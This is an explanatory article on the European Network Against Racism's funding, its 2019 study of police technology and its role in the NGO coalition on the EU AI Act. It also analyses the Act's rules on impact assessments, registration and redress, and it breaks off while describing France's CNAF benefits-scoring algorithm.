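# The European Network Against Racism in the civil-society campaign on the EU AI Act

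## What is the European Network Against Racism, and why did it take up AI law?

The European Network Against Racism (ENAR) is a Brussels-based network of anti-racist organisations from across Europe. It lobbies European Union institutions on equality, migration and policing, and it trains its members and helps to fund them. From 2021 it took part in a broad coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that tried to strengthen fundamental rights in the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Digital rights groups led the coalition, while ENAR came to the subject through its work on the police.

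### Origins, members and money

ENAR goes back to the European Year Against Racism of 1997. Between March and September 1998, more than 600 NGOs met in national and European round tables to discuss whether a permanent network could work, and ENAR dates its own activity from 1998. Its members range from grassroots groups to trade unions and faith-based organisations. In its annual report for 2024, ENAR describes itself as a network of 161 members in 30 countries, although a page of yearly figures in the same report gives 159 organisations. By September 2026, ENAR put the number at "more than 140".

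ENAR had an income of €2,182,844 in 2024, and 58.76% of it was a grant from the European Commission's programme for citizens, equality, rights and values. The ENAR Foundation gave about 9% and the Open Society Foundations about 7%. The European AI Fund, a pool of foundation money for public-interest work on AI, gave €81,809, or just under 4%. Membership fees brought in less than 1%. The Commission also drafted the AI Act, so ENAR was campaigning to change a proposal from its largest funder, which is a common position for NGOs in Brussels.

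That dependence now threatens the network's existence. In July 2026 the European Education and Culture Executive Agency, which manages grants for the Commission, rejected ENAR's proposal for a 2026–2028 operating grant. ENAR (2026) reports that it answered five rounds of questions about its governance and operational capacity and relied on its reserves while it waited. It disputes the agency's assessment, has taken the case to the General Court of the European Union, and warns that it may have to close by the end of 2026. Because of the court case, ENAR does not discuss the agency's reasons in detail, so its account gives only one side. In the Italian newspaper Domani's *L’Ue toglie i fondi all’Enar*, the MEP Scuderi called the level of scrutiny anomalous and asked for an explanation. On 6 October, 186 NGOs issued a statement on the decision (Human Rights Watch, *UE : Cessation du financement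 d’un réseau antiraciste*, 2026).

### The 2019 study of police technology

ENAR's work on AI began to take shape in November 2019, when it published *Data-driven Policing* (Williams and Kind, 2019), a survey of the technology that European police forces were using or trying out. Williams and Kind start with the unequal treatment that minorities already receive, noting that police in England and Wales were more than nine times as likely to stop and search black people. In an EU survey, 66% of respondents of sub-Saharan African background in Austria said that police had stopped them in the previous five years. Williams and Kind then examine what happens when police forces that already treat minorities unequally acquire new tools.

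ENAR published the study but did not write it. The Open Society Foundations supported the work, and two people from the foundations and their legal arm, the Open Society Justice Initiative, managed it. A panel of 13 advisers from universities, NGOs and one AI company helped set its direction. Sarah Chander sat on the panel for ENAR, and Claire Fernandez for European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network of digital rights groups that later helped lead the AI Act coalition. Key information about practice in individual countries came from interviews with panel members, and much of the rest came from official documents, academic articles, NGO reports and the press. The study contains no new data on how any tool performs.

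They group the tools by what the police want to find out.

| Question | Tools | Examples in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this person? | Facial recognition, number-plate cameras, speaker identification, mobile fingerprint scanners | Facial recognition at London's Notting Hill carnival; a leaked Brandenburg police evaluation that mentions a search for caravans with Polish plates |
| Who knows whom? | Social media monitoring, call records, devices that imitate a phone mast, data extraction from phones, body-worn cameras | Police in the UK who watch social media for gang names, colours and clothing |
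| What do the police already know? | Merged and searchable databases | Germany's Police 2020 project; a UK programme to join two national police databases |
| What will happen? | Forecasts about people or places | London's Gangs Matrix; Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System |

Facial recognition misidentifies women and people from minorities more often than others, so it can lead officers to stop the wrong person. A fingerprint scanner may make no such errors and still harm minorities most, because officers stop and scan them more often.

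Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, and the problem lies in the police records it relies on. These records cover the offences people report and the events officers respond to, not all crime, so they depend partly on where officers go and whom they stop. If officers stop black or Roma people more often than others who behave in the same way, the records will hold more entries on those people and the streets where they live. A tool that uses these records will then rate the same people and streets as higher risks. Commanders send more officers to those streets, the officers record more offences, and the next forecast starts from the longer record. Williams and Kind call this a "ratchet effect" and say that the distortion gets worse each year.

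Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a year, but one gets two thirds of the patrols. If detection rises in step with patrols, the police might record 20 offences in that district and 10 in the other. A tool that allocates next year's patrols in proportion to recorded offences will again send two thirds of them to the first district, and the later data will not reveal the mistake. In this simple case the distortion persists without growing, but it grows if commanders send more than a proportional share of patrols to the highest-ranked area, as "hotspot" maps encourage.

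How much patrols distort crime records also depends on the offence. Officers discover much drug possession themselves, but the police usually learn of a burglary from the victim, so patrols should distort burglary records less. Burglary is one of the crimes that the Amsterdam system forecasts, but Williams and Kind do not examine this difference. Bias can also enter the Amsterdam system through figures on age, income and welfare benefits, which it also uses to grade areas red, orange or yellow for the coming two weeks.

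The same reasoning applies to tools that score individuals. One formula for predicting reconviction uses the offender's age at first police sanction and first conviction. A teenager whom the police stop every week is more likely to get an early caution, and so a higher score, than one who behaves the same way but is left alone.

The study documents London's Gangs Matrix more fully than any other case. The Metropolitan Police used this database to track suspected gang members, with an automated red, amber or green ranking for violence, and had entered more than 3,800 people by 2017. Williams and Kind, citing Amnesty International's research, report that 78% of the people on it were black, compared with 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence. About 35% had never committed a serious offence. Housing associations and job centres could also see the data, so a red ranking could affect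 people outside their dealings with the police.

The study is a useful guide to what police forces were buying in 2019, and its account of how bias enters a forecast is plausible, but it does not measure that effect anywhere in Europe. It notes that no European country kept a central record of which forces used predictive tools, and that evaluations were lacking. Because of these gaps, its wording on harm is inconsistent. The introduction says that new technology "is negatively impacting" minorities, while the conclusion refers to a high potential for harm.

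Williams and Kind write that, according to "research studies", the technologies behind predictive policing raised arrests in racialised communities by 30%, but this figure cannot serve as an estimate for Europe. (ENAR uses "racialised" for people whom society treats as belonging to a race and who face racism for it.) Their notes lead to a single article in an American geography journal, and they give no place, period or comparison group. ENAR's *Data-driven policing is leading to racial profiling* (2019), the press release for the launch, repeats the figure without a source.

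The study misreports another figure. It says that the UK's DNA database, which it describes as the largest in the world, included 135,000 young black men, and that they made up 77% of it. That would mean the database covered only about 175,000 people, far too few for the world's largest. The 77% is almost certainly the share of young black men whose DNA the police held.

The choice of countries also limits the study's relevance to EU law. Most of the detailed examples come from the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands. The UK left the EU in January 2020, so the AI Act would never have governed the Metropolitan Police's use of the Gangs Matrix.

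Williams and Kind did not ask for a law either. Their six recommendations were for campaigners to challenge stereotypes about crime, protect their own data, map police technology, use freedom of information requests, organise, and find allies with technical knowledge. They pointed readers to EDRi's list of members for such allies.

### Why better data would not be enough

A few months later, ENAR's *Data racism* went beyond describing police tools and demanded limits on them. The article is undated but refers to a Dutch court ruling of February 2020 as recent. Sarah Chander wrote it as ENAR's Senior Advocacy Officer, making her case against discriminatory AI before the Commission proposed the AI Act. She later moved to EDRi and led the core group of the coalition that campaigned on the law.

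Chander applies the term "data racism" to systems that "either primarily target or disproportionately impact migrants and people of colour". This definition does not depend on accuracy, so a facial recognition system that never made a mistake would still fall under it if the police put the cameras only in districts where minorities live.

Chander's examples extend beyond the police. In the Netherlands, the authorities used the SyRI system to try to predict benefit fraud, mainly in low-income areas with many residents of migrant background. A court found that the system breached human rights. Another Dutch system, ProKid, estimated how likely children under 12 were to become criminals. At the EU's borders, the iBorderCtrl project used facial recognition to judge whether travellers were telling the truth. Chander accepts that authorities profiled minorities long before they had computers. In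 her view, the new problem is that a machine's decisions look neutral and are therefore harder to challenge.

The definition is broad and arguably leaves no room for justification. EU equality law allows a rule that disadvantages one ethnic group more than others if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Chander's definition includes no such test, so a fraud detector that flagged more people of migrant background would count as data racism even if its predictions were correct. She would probably reply by pointing to what she calls structural racism, meaning historical injustice, lasting inequality in housing, health care, education and work, and repeated state violence. On this view, accurate data about an unequal society still reflect its inequality, and an authority that acts on the data perpetuates it.

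This is why Chander had little patience with the usual remedies of fairness metrics, ethics training and more diverse staff, which make sense only if every system can be repaired. She borrowed a distinction from Nani Jansen Reventlow, then director of the Digital Freedom Fund, between regulation (how to make automated decisions fair and transparent) and "red lines" (whether to use AI at all). Chander wanted discrimination to be a red line.

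Oyidiya Oji, ENAR's adviser on digital rights, took up the argument while the AI Act was under negotiation. In a keynote speech in Estonia on 26 January 2023, she called structural racism the root of the problem with AI, according to the summary in ENAR's *Conference on AI and Human Rights*. That spring she spoke to the European AI & Society Fund, one of ENAR's funders. In the fund's *Interview with Oyidiya Oji from the European Network Against Racism*, she used Renée Cummings's phrase "data trauma" for training data that comes out of the past pain and rejection of marginalised groups. Oji said that using such data to plan the future treats the past as if it had been perfect. She argued from principle and cited no tests of particular systems.

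Oji also gave a more practical reason for working on the law, which was that many of ENAR's members deal with migration. ENAR therefore made AI at the borders a priority, and at the end of 2022 it joined #ProtectNotSurveil, a smaller coalition on AI in migration and policing.

### The law and its timetable

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, usually described by the Commission as four levels. The Act bans a short list of practices. It allows high-risk systems but imposes special duties on them, including rules on the quality of training data. Most of these systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which includes police work, migration and border control, recruitment, education and access to public benefits. Systems at the third level mainly face transparency duties, so that people know, for instance, when they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else, which is most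 AI, faces few new obligations. Because ENAR doubted that flawed systems could be repaired, it mattered a great deal to ENAR which police and migration uses the Act banned and which it classed as high-risk.

The duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", including public bodies, except for personal and non-professional use. A police force that buys a forecasting tool is a deployer, but a person the tool flags is neither a deployer nor a provider. The 2021 draft called deployers "users".

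The Act's first stated purpose is to improve the EU's internal market, while also protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It stops member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless it expressly authorises them, so campaigners who failed to get a restriction into the Act could not count on getting it from a national parliament.

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Negotiators from the three institutions then met in trilogues, the closed talks that settle the final text of most EU laws, and reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, the Council followed in May, and the Act entered into force in August. When ENAR joined #ProtectNotSurveil, the governments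 were finishing their position and Parliament was about six months from adopting its own.

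## What part did ENAR play in the coalition?

ENAR signed nine of the 13 coalition letters and statements on the AI Act in the table, but it is not on any of the published lists of drafters. From the end of 2022 it worked more closely with the groups that drafted them, mostly on migration, and also organised events for its own members.

| Date | Subject | Addressed to | Signatories | Drafters or organisers | ENAR |
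|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2021 | Red lines for AI | Commission | 62 | EDRi sent it | Signed |
| 30 November 2021 | The whole Act | Council, Parliament, governments | 114 to 123 | Ten groups | Signed |
| 1 March 2022 | Predictive policing | Council, Parliament, governments | 45 | Fair Trials and EDRi | Signed |
| 17 October 2022 | The Council's draft | Czech presidency, ministers | 11 | Not named | Absent |
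| December 2022 | Migration | All three institutions, governments | 165 groups, 30 individuals | Four groups | Signed; named as a supporter |
| April 2023 | Parliament's vote | MEPs | 76 | 14 groups | Signed |
| 12 July 2023 | Start of trilogues | All three institutions | 150 | 13 groups | Signed |
| 7 September 2023 | High-risk loophole | EU legislators | Over 115 | EDRi, Access Now, BEUC | Signed |
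| 19 September 2023 | Police technology | EU policymakers | 115, some of them individuals | EDRi | Absent |
| September 2023 | Rule of law | EU legislators | 68 | Three groups | Absent |
| 23 October 2023 | Parliament's position | Parliament's two rapporteurs | 12 | Not named | Signed |
| 29 November 2023 | The Council's position | Council | 15 or 16 | Not named | Signed |
| 8 December 2023 | Final trilogue | All three institutions | 70 groups, 34 individuals | Not named | Absent |

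Several groups usually posted each text on their own websites, so the same letter can turn up as Amnesty International's, EDRi's or ENAR's.

### How the coalition worked

The core group under Sarah Chander did most of the drafting. Fair Trials' *EU must ban predictive AI systems in policing and criminal justice* quotes her as EDRi's Senior Policy Adviser.

Three general statements list their drafters. Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) lists ten, Amnesty International's *European Parliament* (2023) lists 14, and Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, the trilogue statement of July 2023, lists 13. Eight organisations are on all three lists: EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Bits of Freedom, the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials, the Panoptykon Foundation and the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented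 Migrants (PICUM). Between them, they cover digital rights, disability, criminal justice and migration. None of the lists includes an organisation that works mainly on racism.

Seven of the eight also signed the October 2022 letter to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections* lists only 11 signatories, and ENAR is not among them. (The European Disability Forum gives the total as 12 but also names only 11.) This short list is probably the best guide to who belonged to the core at that point.

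Organisations in the core wrote about subjects they knew. For more detail, the April 2023 statement refers readers to AlgorithmWatch on the EU database, Panoptykon on informing people affected by AI, the European Disability Forum on accessibility and Fair Trials on predictive policing.

Other organisations could join once a text was finished. An organiser's e-mail about the January 2021 letter, which a user reposted on the French site Seenthis, included the finished letter. Anyone who wanted to sign had to reply by 5 p.m. on 7 January, four days before the planned publication, and the organisers kept the list of names in a shared online document. If this was the usual procedure, organisations had to do little more than read the letter and send an e-mail to sign it.

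The coalition wrote to whichever institution was about to decide and adjusted its tone to the reader. Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023) went to Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the rapporteurs who negotiated the Act on Parliament's behalf. The signatories praised Parliament's position and asked them to defend it in the next day's trilogue. Five weeks later, in ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), the signatories told the governments that the Act's credibility was "hanging by a thread" and asked them to change course.

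### ENAR's first signatures

The first coalition letter ENAR signed was EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), which went to six members of the Commission three months before the draft law came out. Its 62 signatories were EDRi, 14 of EDRi's members and 47 others, so the total somewhat overstates the number of independent signatories. One of the letter's three closing demands was for the EU to include marginalised and affected communities in making AI law. The coalition partly met that standard itself, since disabled people had their own federation among the regular drafters, but racialised people had no equivalent.

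ENAR is on every version of the list of organisations that signed the statement of 30 November 2021, always as a signatory only, but sources give different totals. The original text gives 114, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* has 115 numbered names, and EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives 120 (EDRi and 119 others). Most likely, the list stayed open. Human Rights Watch, for example, is on EDRi's list but not on AlgorithmWatch's, and by October 2022 the coalition was citing 123 signatories. Two totals from 2023 also rose after publication, from 150 to 151 for the July statement and from 115 to 116 for the one on police technology.

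According to EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to ban predictive AI systems* (2022), Fair Trials and EDRi led a call in March 2022 for a ban on predictive policing. ENAR was one of the 45 signatories. The European Criminal Bar Association's copy of the joint text, *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI* (2022), recommends Williams and Kind's 2019 police study for ENAR as a source of examples and further analysis. The signatories wrote that discrimination in policing is so ingrained that "all such systems will reinforce such outcomes". The study could not support a claim that broad, because Williams and Kind had not measured the effect of any system.

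### #ProtectNotSurveil

ENAR was more closely involved in the migration statement of December 2022, Access Now's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*. ("People on the move" is the coalition's term for migrants, asylum seekers and refugees.) Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab, a research group at York University in Canada, wrote the statement. ENAR was one of nine organisations that, along with three academics, gave their "support". That might have meant commenting on a draft or only helping to find signatories, but it was more than the role of the 150-plus organisations that simply signed.

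Access Now later wrote that nearly 200 organisations had backed the statement, but the list has 165 entries for organisations, at least two of them duplicates, and 30 for individuals.

#ProtectNotSurveil grew out of this statement, which is why its starting date varies. Oji puts ENAR's entry at the end of 2022, while Access Now's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move* announces the launch of the coalition's website on 9 February 2023, under the leadership of the same four organisations. Oji (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Migration*, explains that everything began with the joint statement and that the response made the campaign possible. ENAR was therefore involved before the coalition had a public face, though not as one of its leaders.

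The new coalition brought digital rights groups together with migrant and social justice organisations. It wanted the AI Act to ban some uses of AI in migration, classify more systems as high-risk, cover the EU's migration databases, and require transparency.

### The statements of 2023

ENAR's role in the larger coalition changed little until the autumn. It signed the April appeal to MEPs and the trilogue statement, which EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023) dates to 12 July. ENAR republished the full statement in *The EU AI Act Must Limit Surveillance*, with a short introduction and a three-point summary of the demands. It mentioned structural inequalities there but added no analysis of race or racism to the drafters' text.

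ENAR also signed Access Now's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, which was well outside its usual subjects. The text concerned a change that would let developers decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. EDRi and Access Now published it on 7 September with BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and many consumer groups signed it, according to EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023). The issue mattered to ENAR because developers could use the change to exempt benefits or recruitment tools from the rules for high-risk systems.

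ENAR did not sign the statement closest to its own work, which came out twelve days later. Amnesty International's *EU policymakers* (2023) dealt with AI in policing, migration and national security, and Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations* names EDRi as its coordinator. ENAR evidently did not object to the content, because the letter it signed in November refers readers to this statement for the full list of recommendations. ENAR also did not sign Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law* (2023), which the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, the European Civic Forum and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law drafted.

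The two short letters of late 2023 are the best evidence that ENAR had moved towards the centre of the coalition. ENAR was one of 12 signatories to the 23 October letter to the rapporteurs. The 29 November letter to the Council has 15 names in ENAR's copy, but EDRi's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) gives the number as 16.

ENAR's place on the short lists of organisations on the October and November letters is weak evidence that it helped write them. Neither letter names its drafters, and both list organisations that had not helped to draft the July statement. There were four among the 12 in October (ENAR, the Border Violence Monitoring Network and two Spanish groups, Algorights and Lafede.cat) and six among the 15 in November. ENAR had become one of the groups that the coalition's core could quickly call on, and it may have commented on the wording, but nothing published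 shows that it wrote any of either letter.

ENAR did not sign every urgent letter either. Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), the "Do not trade away our rights!" letter of 8 December, lists 70 organisations and 34 individuals but not ENAR. The organisers sent it while the final trilogue, due to start on 6 December, was still under way, so ENAR may have missed the deadline to sign. That seems more likely than a disagreement, since the letter repeats demands that ENAR had signed nine days earlier.

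### What a network adds, and what a signature proves

Oji argues that ENAR belongs in the coalition because, without racial justice movements, digital rights groups have an incomplete picture of the harm that technology does. ENAR's members often work directly with the people affected and may notice a new police scanner or a strange benefits decision before policy staff in Brussels do. Its national members can also approach MEPs from their own countries, which Oji describes as one of the lessons of #ProtectNotSurveil.

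ENAR's signature alone does not show whether it used these advantages, how many hours it spent on a text, or whether any of its roughly 160 members read the text, lobbied for it or knew about it. Nor does it show that ENAR ranked the demands as the drafters did. EDRi attached a note to the November 2021 statement calling it a "baseline agreement" and explaining that some signatories held more specific and extensive positions. ENAR's signature therefore commits it only to the minimum that all the groups could accept, and evidence of its own views has to come from what it wrote itself.

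### Roundtables, training and contact with MEPs

ENAR directed its own work on AI mainly at its members. In 2020, after the police study, it published a toolkit on racial bias in recruitment software. Between February and June 2023 it held national roundtables in Greece, Croatia and Denmark, choosing migration, law enforcement and welfare as the main topics. It planned to organise each one with a member's support and to invite a digital rights expert from the country.

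The Athens meeting took place on 24 February 2023 at the European Parliament's office on Syntagma Square. ENAR's *First national roundtable on AI and migration* names the Greek Council for Refugees as co-organiser. Its staff attended, along with other NGOs, journalists and researchers. The guest speaker was Eleftherios Chelioudakis, a lawyer and co-founder of the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis.

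Chelioudakis described three systems. In 2019, the Greek police signed a €4 million contract, three quarters of it paid by the Commission, for portable devices that scan faces and fingerprints during police stops. Homo Digitalis complained to the Greek data protection authority, which opened an investigation in August 2020. The police acquired the devices in late 2021 but, according to Homo Digitalis, were not using them.

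The KENTAUROS system was to watch asylum seekers' accommodation on the Greek islands with cameras, drones and software that flags unusual behaviour. In February 2022, Homo Digitalis and its partners asked the authority to investigate it. By the time Oji wrote up the meeting, the authority had fined the migration ministry over KENTAUROS and another system, the largest penalty a Greek public body had ever received. The third case was a coastguard tender worth about €900,000 for software, including bots that the platforms would not detect, to monitor social media. Homo Digitalis and others had also asked for an investigation of the tender but were still waiting for a reply.

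These are the most concrete cases in ENAR's work on AI and migration, and they show what a complaint to a regulator can achieve. But Homo Digitalis and its partners deserve the credit for the complaints. ENAR provided an audience of organisations that might use the same methods. Oji's report recommends that several groups file freedom of information requests together because joint requests carry more weight.

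The aims of the Athens meeting also show how new the subject was to the network. More than two years after signing the red lines letter, ENAR wanted to present digital rights as a new area of its work, get to know its Greek members better and gauge interest. Oji explains that a lack of money and staff leaves member organisations little time to study new technology. In her interview with the European AI & Society Fund, she also mentions online and in-person training, and admits that reaching all the members is difficult. ENAR's early signatures therefore probably reflected the views of its Brussels office more than any campaign among its members.

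ENAR also had its own access to Parliament. On 21 and 22 March 2023, less than three months before Parliament adopted its position on the Act, ENAR and MEPs co-hosted an anti-racism and diversity week there, attended by 150 activists and organisations. Oji describes panels on racial discrimination and the policies available against it, but mentions no session on AI. ENAR could have raised the Act with sympathetic MEPs at the event, but there is no public account of whether it did.

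ENAR published the Athens report in 2024, after Parliament had approved the Act. The Greek cases came too late to inform the negotiations, but they could help members challenge systems already in use.

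## What did the coalition ask for on impact assessments, transparency and redress, and what did it get?

To challenge an AI system, people have to know that an authority or company is using it, what harm it might do them and where they can complain. But the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act put most duties on developers, set up a public register that did not list who was using each system, and gave the people affected no right to complain or to receive an explanation.

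The coalition asked for changes on all three points in November 2021 and again in July 2023, and ENAR signed both statements. On 3 April 2024, with the law almost final, the coalition used Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) to compare the result with its demands. It claimed two successes: the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and the registration of systems by the public authorities that use them. The analysis names eleven contributors from digital rights, disability and human rights groups. None is from ENAR, although the credits thank the whole coalition for its support.

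### Fundamental rights impact assessments

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a deployer's written assessment, made before first use, of how a high-risk system may affect people's rights. The case for requiring one is that a developer can test a product but cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use it. Amnesty International and the other signatories of the 2021 statement therefore wanted deployers to assess each planned use of a high-risk system. They would have to name the groups likely to be affected and consider fundamental rights, accessibility for disabled people, the environment and the wider public interest. In July 2023 the coalition added, in Access Now's *Civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, that the duty should bind both public and private deployers, and that they should publish the assessment and "meaningfully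 engage civil society and affected people" in making it.

The Commission's draft did not require fundamental rights impact assessments. *Fundamental rights impact assessments under the EU AI Act* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024) traces the duty to the position that Parliament took into the trilogues in 2023. The coalition had asked for it since 2021. Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and of national human rights institutions, also backed it. They represent more than 60 public authorities, and they urged the negotiators to adopt Parliament's version, apply it to companies as well as public bodies, and keep the requirement for feedback from equality bodies and civil society.

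The final duty is narrower. *Article 27*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, applies it to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A private company that ranks job applicants with AI does not have to carry out a FRIA, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list.

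The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them, explain how staff will oversee the system, and say what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain internally. The list does not include accessibility or the environment. The duty covers only the first use, and in similar cases a deployer may rely on an older assessment or on one by the provider. It must update the information when circumstances change.

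After finishing the assessment, the deployer sends the results on a standard form to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It does not have to publish the full assessment or consult anyone. According to the 2024 analysis by Amnesty International and others, negotiators removed mandatory consultation in the last stages of the talks. A recital still mentions that deployers "could" involve affected groups and civil society, but recitals create no duties.

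The contributors also object that deployers must list risks without having to decide whether those risks are acceptable or to prevent them where possible. This is the most serious weakness of Article 27. A benefits office could write that its new tool will probably flag single mothers too often, send in the form and switch the tool on. The office might well break equality law, but it would have complied with Article 27. The contributors slightly overstate the problem when they add that deployers only have to plan what to do after harm has happened, because the assessment must also cover human oversight, which is meant to catch errors earlier.

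### The EU database

The 2021 draft included an EU database of high-risk systems, but only providers had to register them. The public could have learned that a company sold a fraud detector, but not which benefits offices had bought it. The 2021 signatories wanted users to register every deployment, along with its purpose, the people affected and the results of the FRIA. In 2023 the coalition asked that public-sector users be required to register all their AI systems, including those outside the high-risk list.

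The European Commission's *Article 49* extends registration to deployers, but only to public authorities, EU bodies and those acting on their behalf. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, these deployers give their name and contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of the FRIA and any data protection impact assessment. The provider's entry includes the system's purpose and a brief description of the data the system uses and how it works. Article 71 makes the open part of the database searchable and machine-readable, which the coalition had also requested.

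The rules on FRIAs and on registration cover different sets of deployers, so what the public can learn about a system depends on who is using it.

| Deployer and use | FRIA? | Must register its use? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office that assesses eligibility | Yes | Yes | The office's entry, with a summary of the FRIA |
| Police force that assesses the risk of reoffending | Yes | Yes, in the closed section | Nothing |
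| Bank that scores loan applicants | Yes | No | The provider's entry only |
| Private company that ranks job applicants | No | No | The provider's entry only |

Only deployers that have to register must publish a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), although the coalition's analysis states that deployers in general must in principle do so. A bank doesn't have to register. It reports its results to the authority, and its customers may never see them.

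The closed section lists high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can access it, and its entries contain less information than those in the public section. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows which fields are left blank. Providers omit the description of the data and the operating logic, and police forces omit the summary of the FRIA, although the market surveillance authority should normally receive the assessment's results separately. The 2024 analysis calls this carve-out the database's major shortcoming. It also covers the systems that mattered most to ENAR, whose 2019 study had found no central record of police tools. The Act creates something close to that record, but the people who wanted it cannot access it.

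Providers who decide that a system on the high-risk list is not in fact high-risk must register it too. Since the 2026 amendments, they have only had to name the legal ground for their decision, not summarise their reasons.

The coalition did better on another transparency demand than its own analysis suggests. The 2021 signatories wanted people to be told when a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them. Article 26(11) of the Act requires deployers, including private ones, to inform people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make such decisions. A rejected job applicant should therefore learn if AI played a part, even though the employer is not in the database. For police systems, the Act refers instead to the weaker information rules in EU data protection law for law enforcement.

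### Complaints and explanations

In 2021 the coalition asked for individuals to have a right not to be subject to systems that break the Act and a right to a clear explanation of any decision taken with the help of AI. It also asked for an effective remedy for individuals and groups, and a procedure for public interest organisations in which a complaint "should trigger an investigation". The 2023 statement added a right for affected people to complain and to have someone represent them.

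The coalition got two short articles. Under one of them, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures.

As worded, Article 85 lets public interest organisations complain if they are incorporated, since an incorporated association is a legal person. Amnesty International and the other contributors were therefore wrong when they wrote in April 2024 that the Act did not let such organisations complain. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, adds that a complainant does not need to show a specific interest or legal standing. ENAR could therefore complain about a welfare algorithm without first finding someone the algorithm had harmed.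 Equinet and ENNHRI had asked for this because victims often cannot know that an algorithm has treated them unfairly.

The contributors were right, though, that the Act contains no right to representation. An organisation that complains under Article 85 acts in its own name and cannot exercise the rights of a particular claimant or jobseeker. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows people to authorise a non-profit body to act for them. It also lets complainants go to court if the data protection authority does not handle their complaint, or does not report on it within three months. Article 85 does not guarantee an investigation or a decision, and it sets no deadline for a reply.

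Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, advised campaigners to demand that national authorities give complainants feedback. Iwańska had also contributed to the April analysis, and may by then have seen the outcome of the procedure as a bigger problem than access to it.

The official answer to the criticism, given in Recital 170 of the AI Act, is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems. Article 85 leaves those remedies intact. This is a fair reason not to duplicate equality law, but existing remedies help less when a claimant cannot prove what the system did, which is why the right to an explanation matters.

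That right is in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system on the Annex III list, again except for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The coalition had asked for explanations of decisions involving any system under the Act. EU and national law can also restrict the right, and it does not apply where EU law already provides the same one.

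An academic comment for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may add little in practice to the GDPR. But the GDPR's rules on automated decisions are aimed at decisions made without meaningful human involvement, while Article 86 also covers decisions by an official who relies on a score. The coalition cannot take sole credit for this right, since BEUC, the European consumer organisation, writes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it had "successfully called for" the right.

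Article 110 also allows collective court actions, by adding the AI Act to the laws that organisations can enforce under the EU directive on representative actions. It has applied since 27 July 2026 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). But the directive protects consumers against traders, and only bodies that a member state has designated may sue. A consumer association could use it against a bank whose credit scoring broke the Act, but an anti-racist network could hardly use it against a police force or an asylum office. Equinet and ENNHRI had warned during the trilogues that limiting collective redress to consumer law would leave such a gap.

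### The French benefits algorithm

A lawsuit in France offers a test of how useful these articles are. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), which runs the family branch of French welfare, uses an algorithm to decide whose benefits to check for overpayments and errors. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), it analyses the data of more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores every month. Couturier, a French MP, describes in a question to the minister, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, how the algorithm assigns a coefficient to each of a set of variables. Having a low income, being unemployed, or receiving the minimum income or a disability benefit raises the score, and a high score makes a check more likely. Two parents who made the same mistake on a form could face different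 odds of a check because one of them is out of work.

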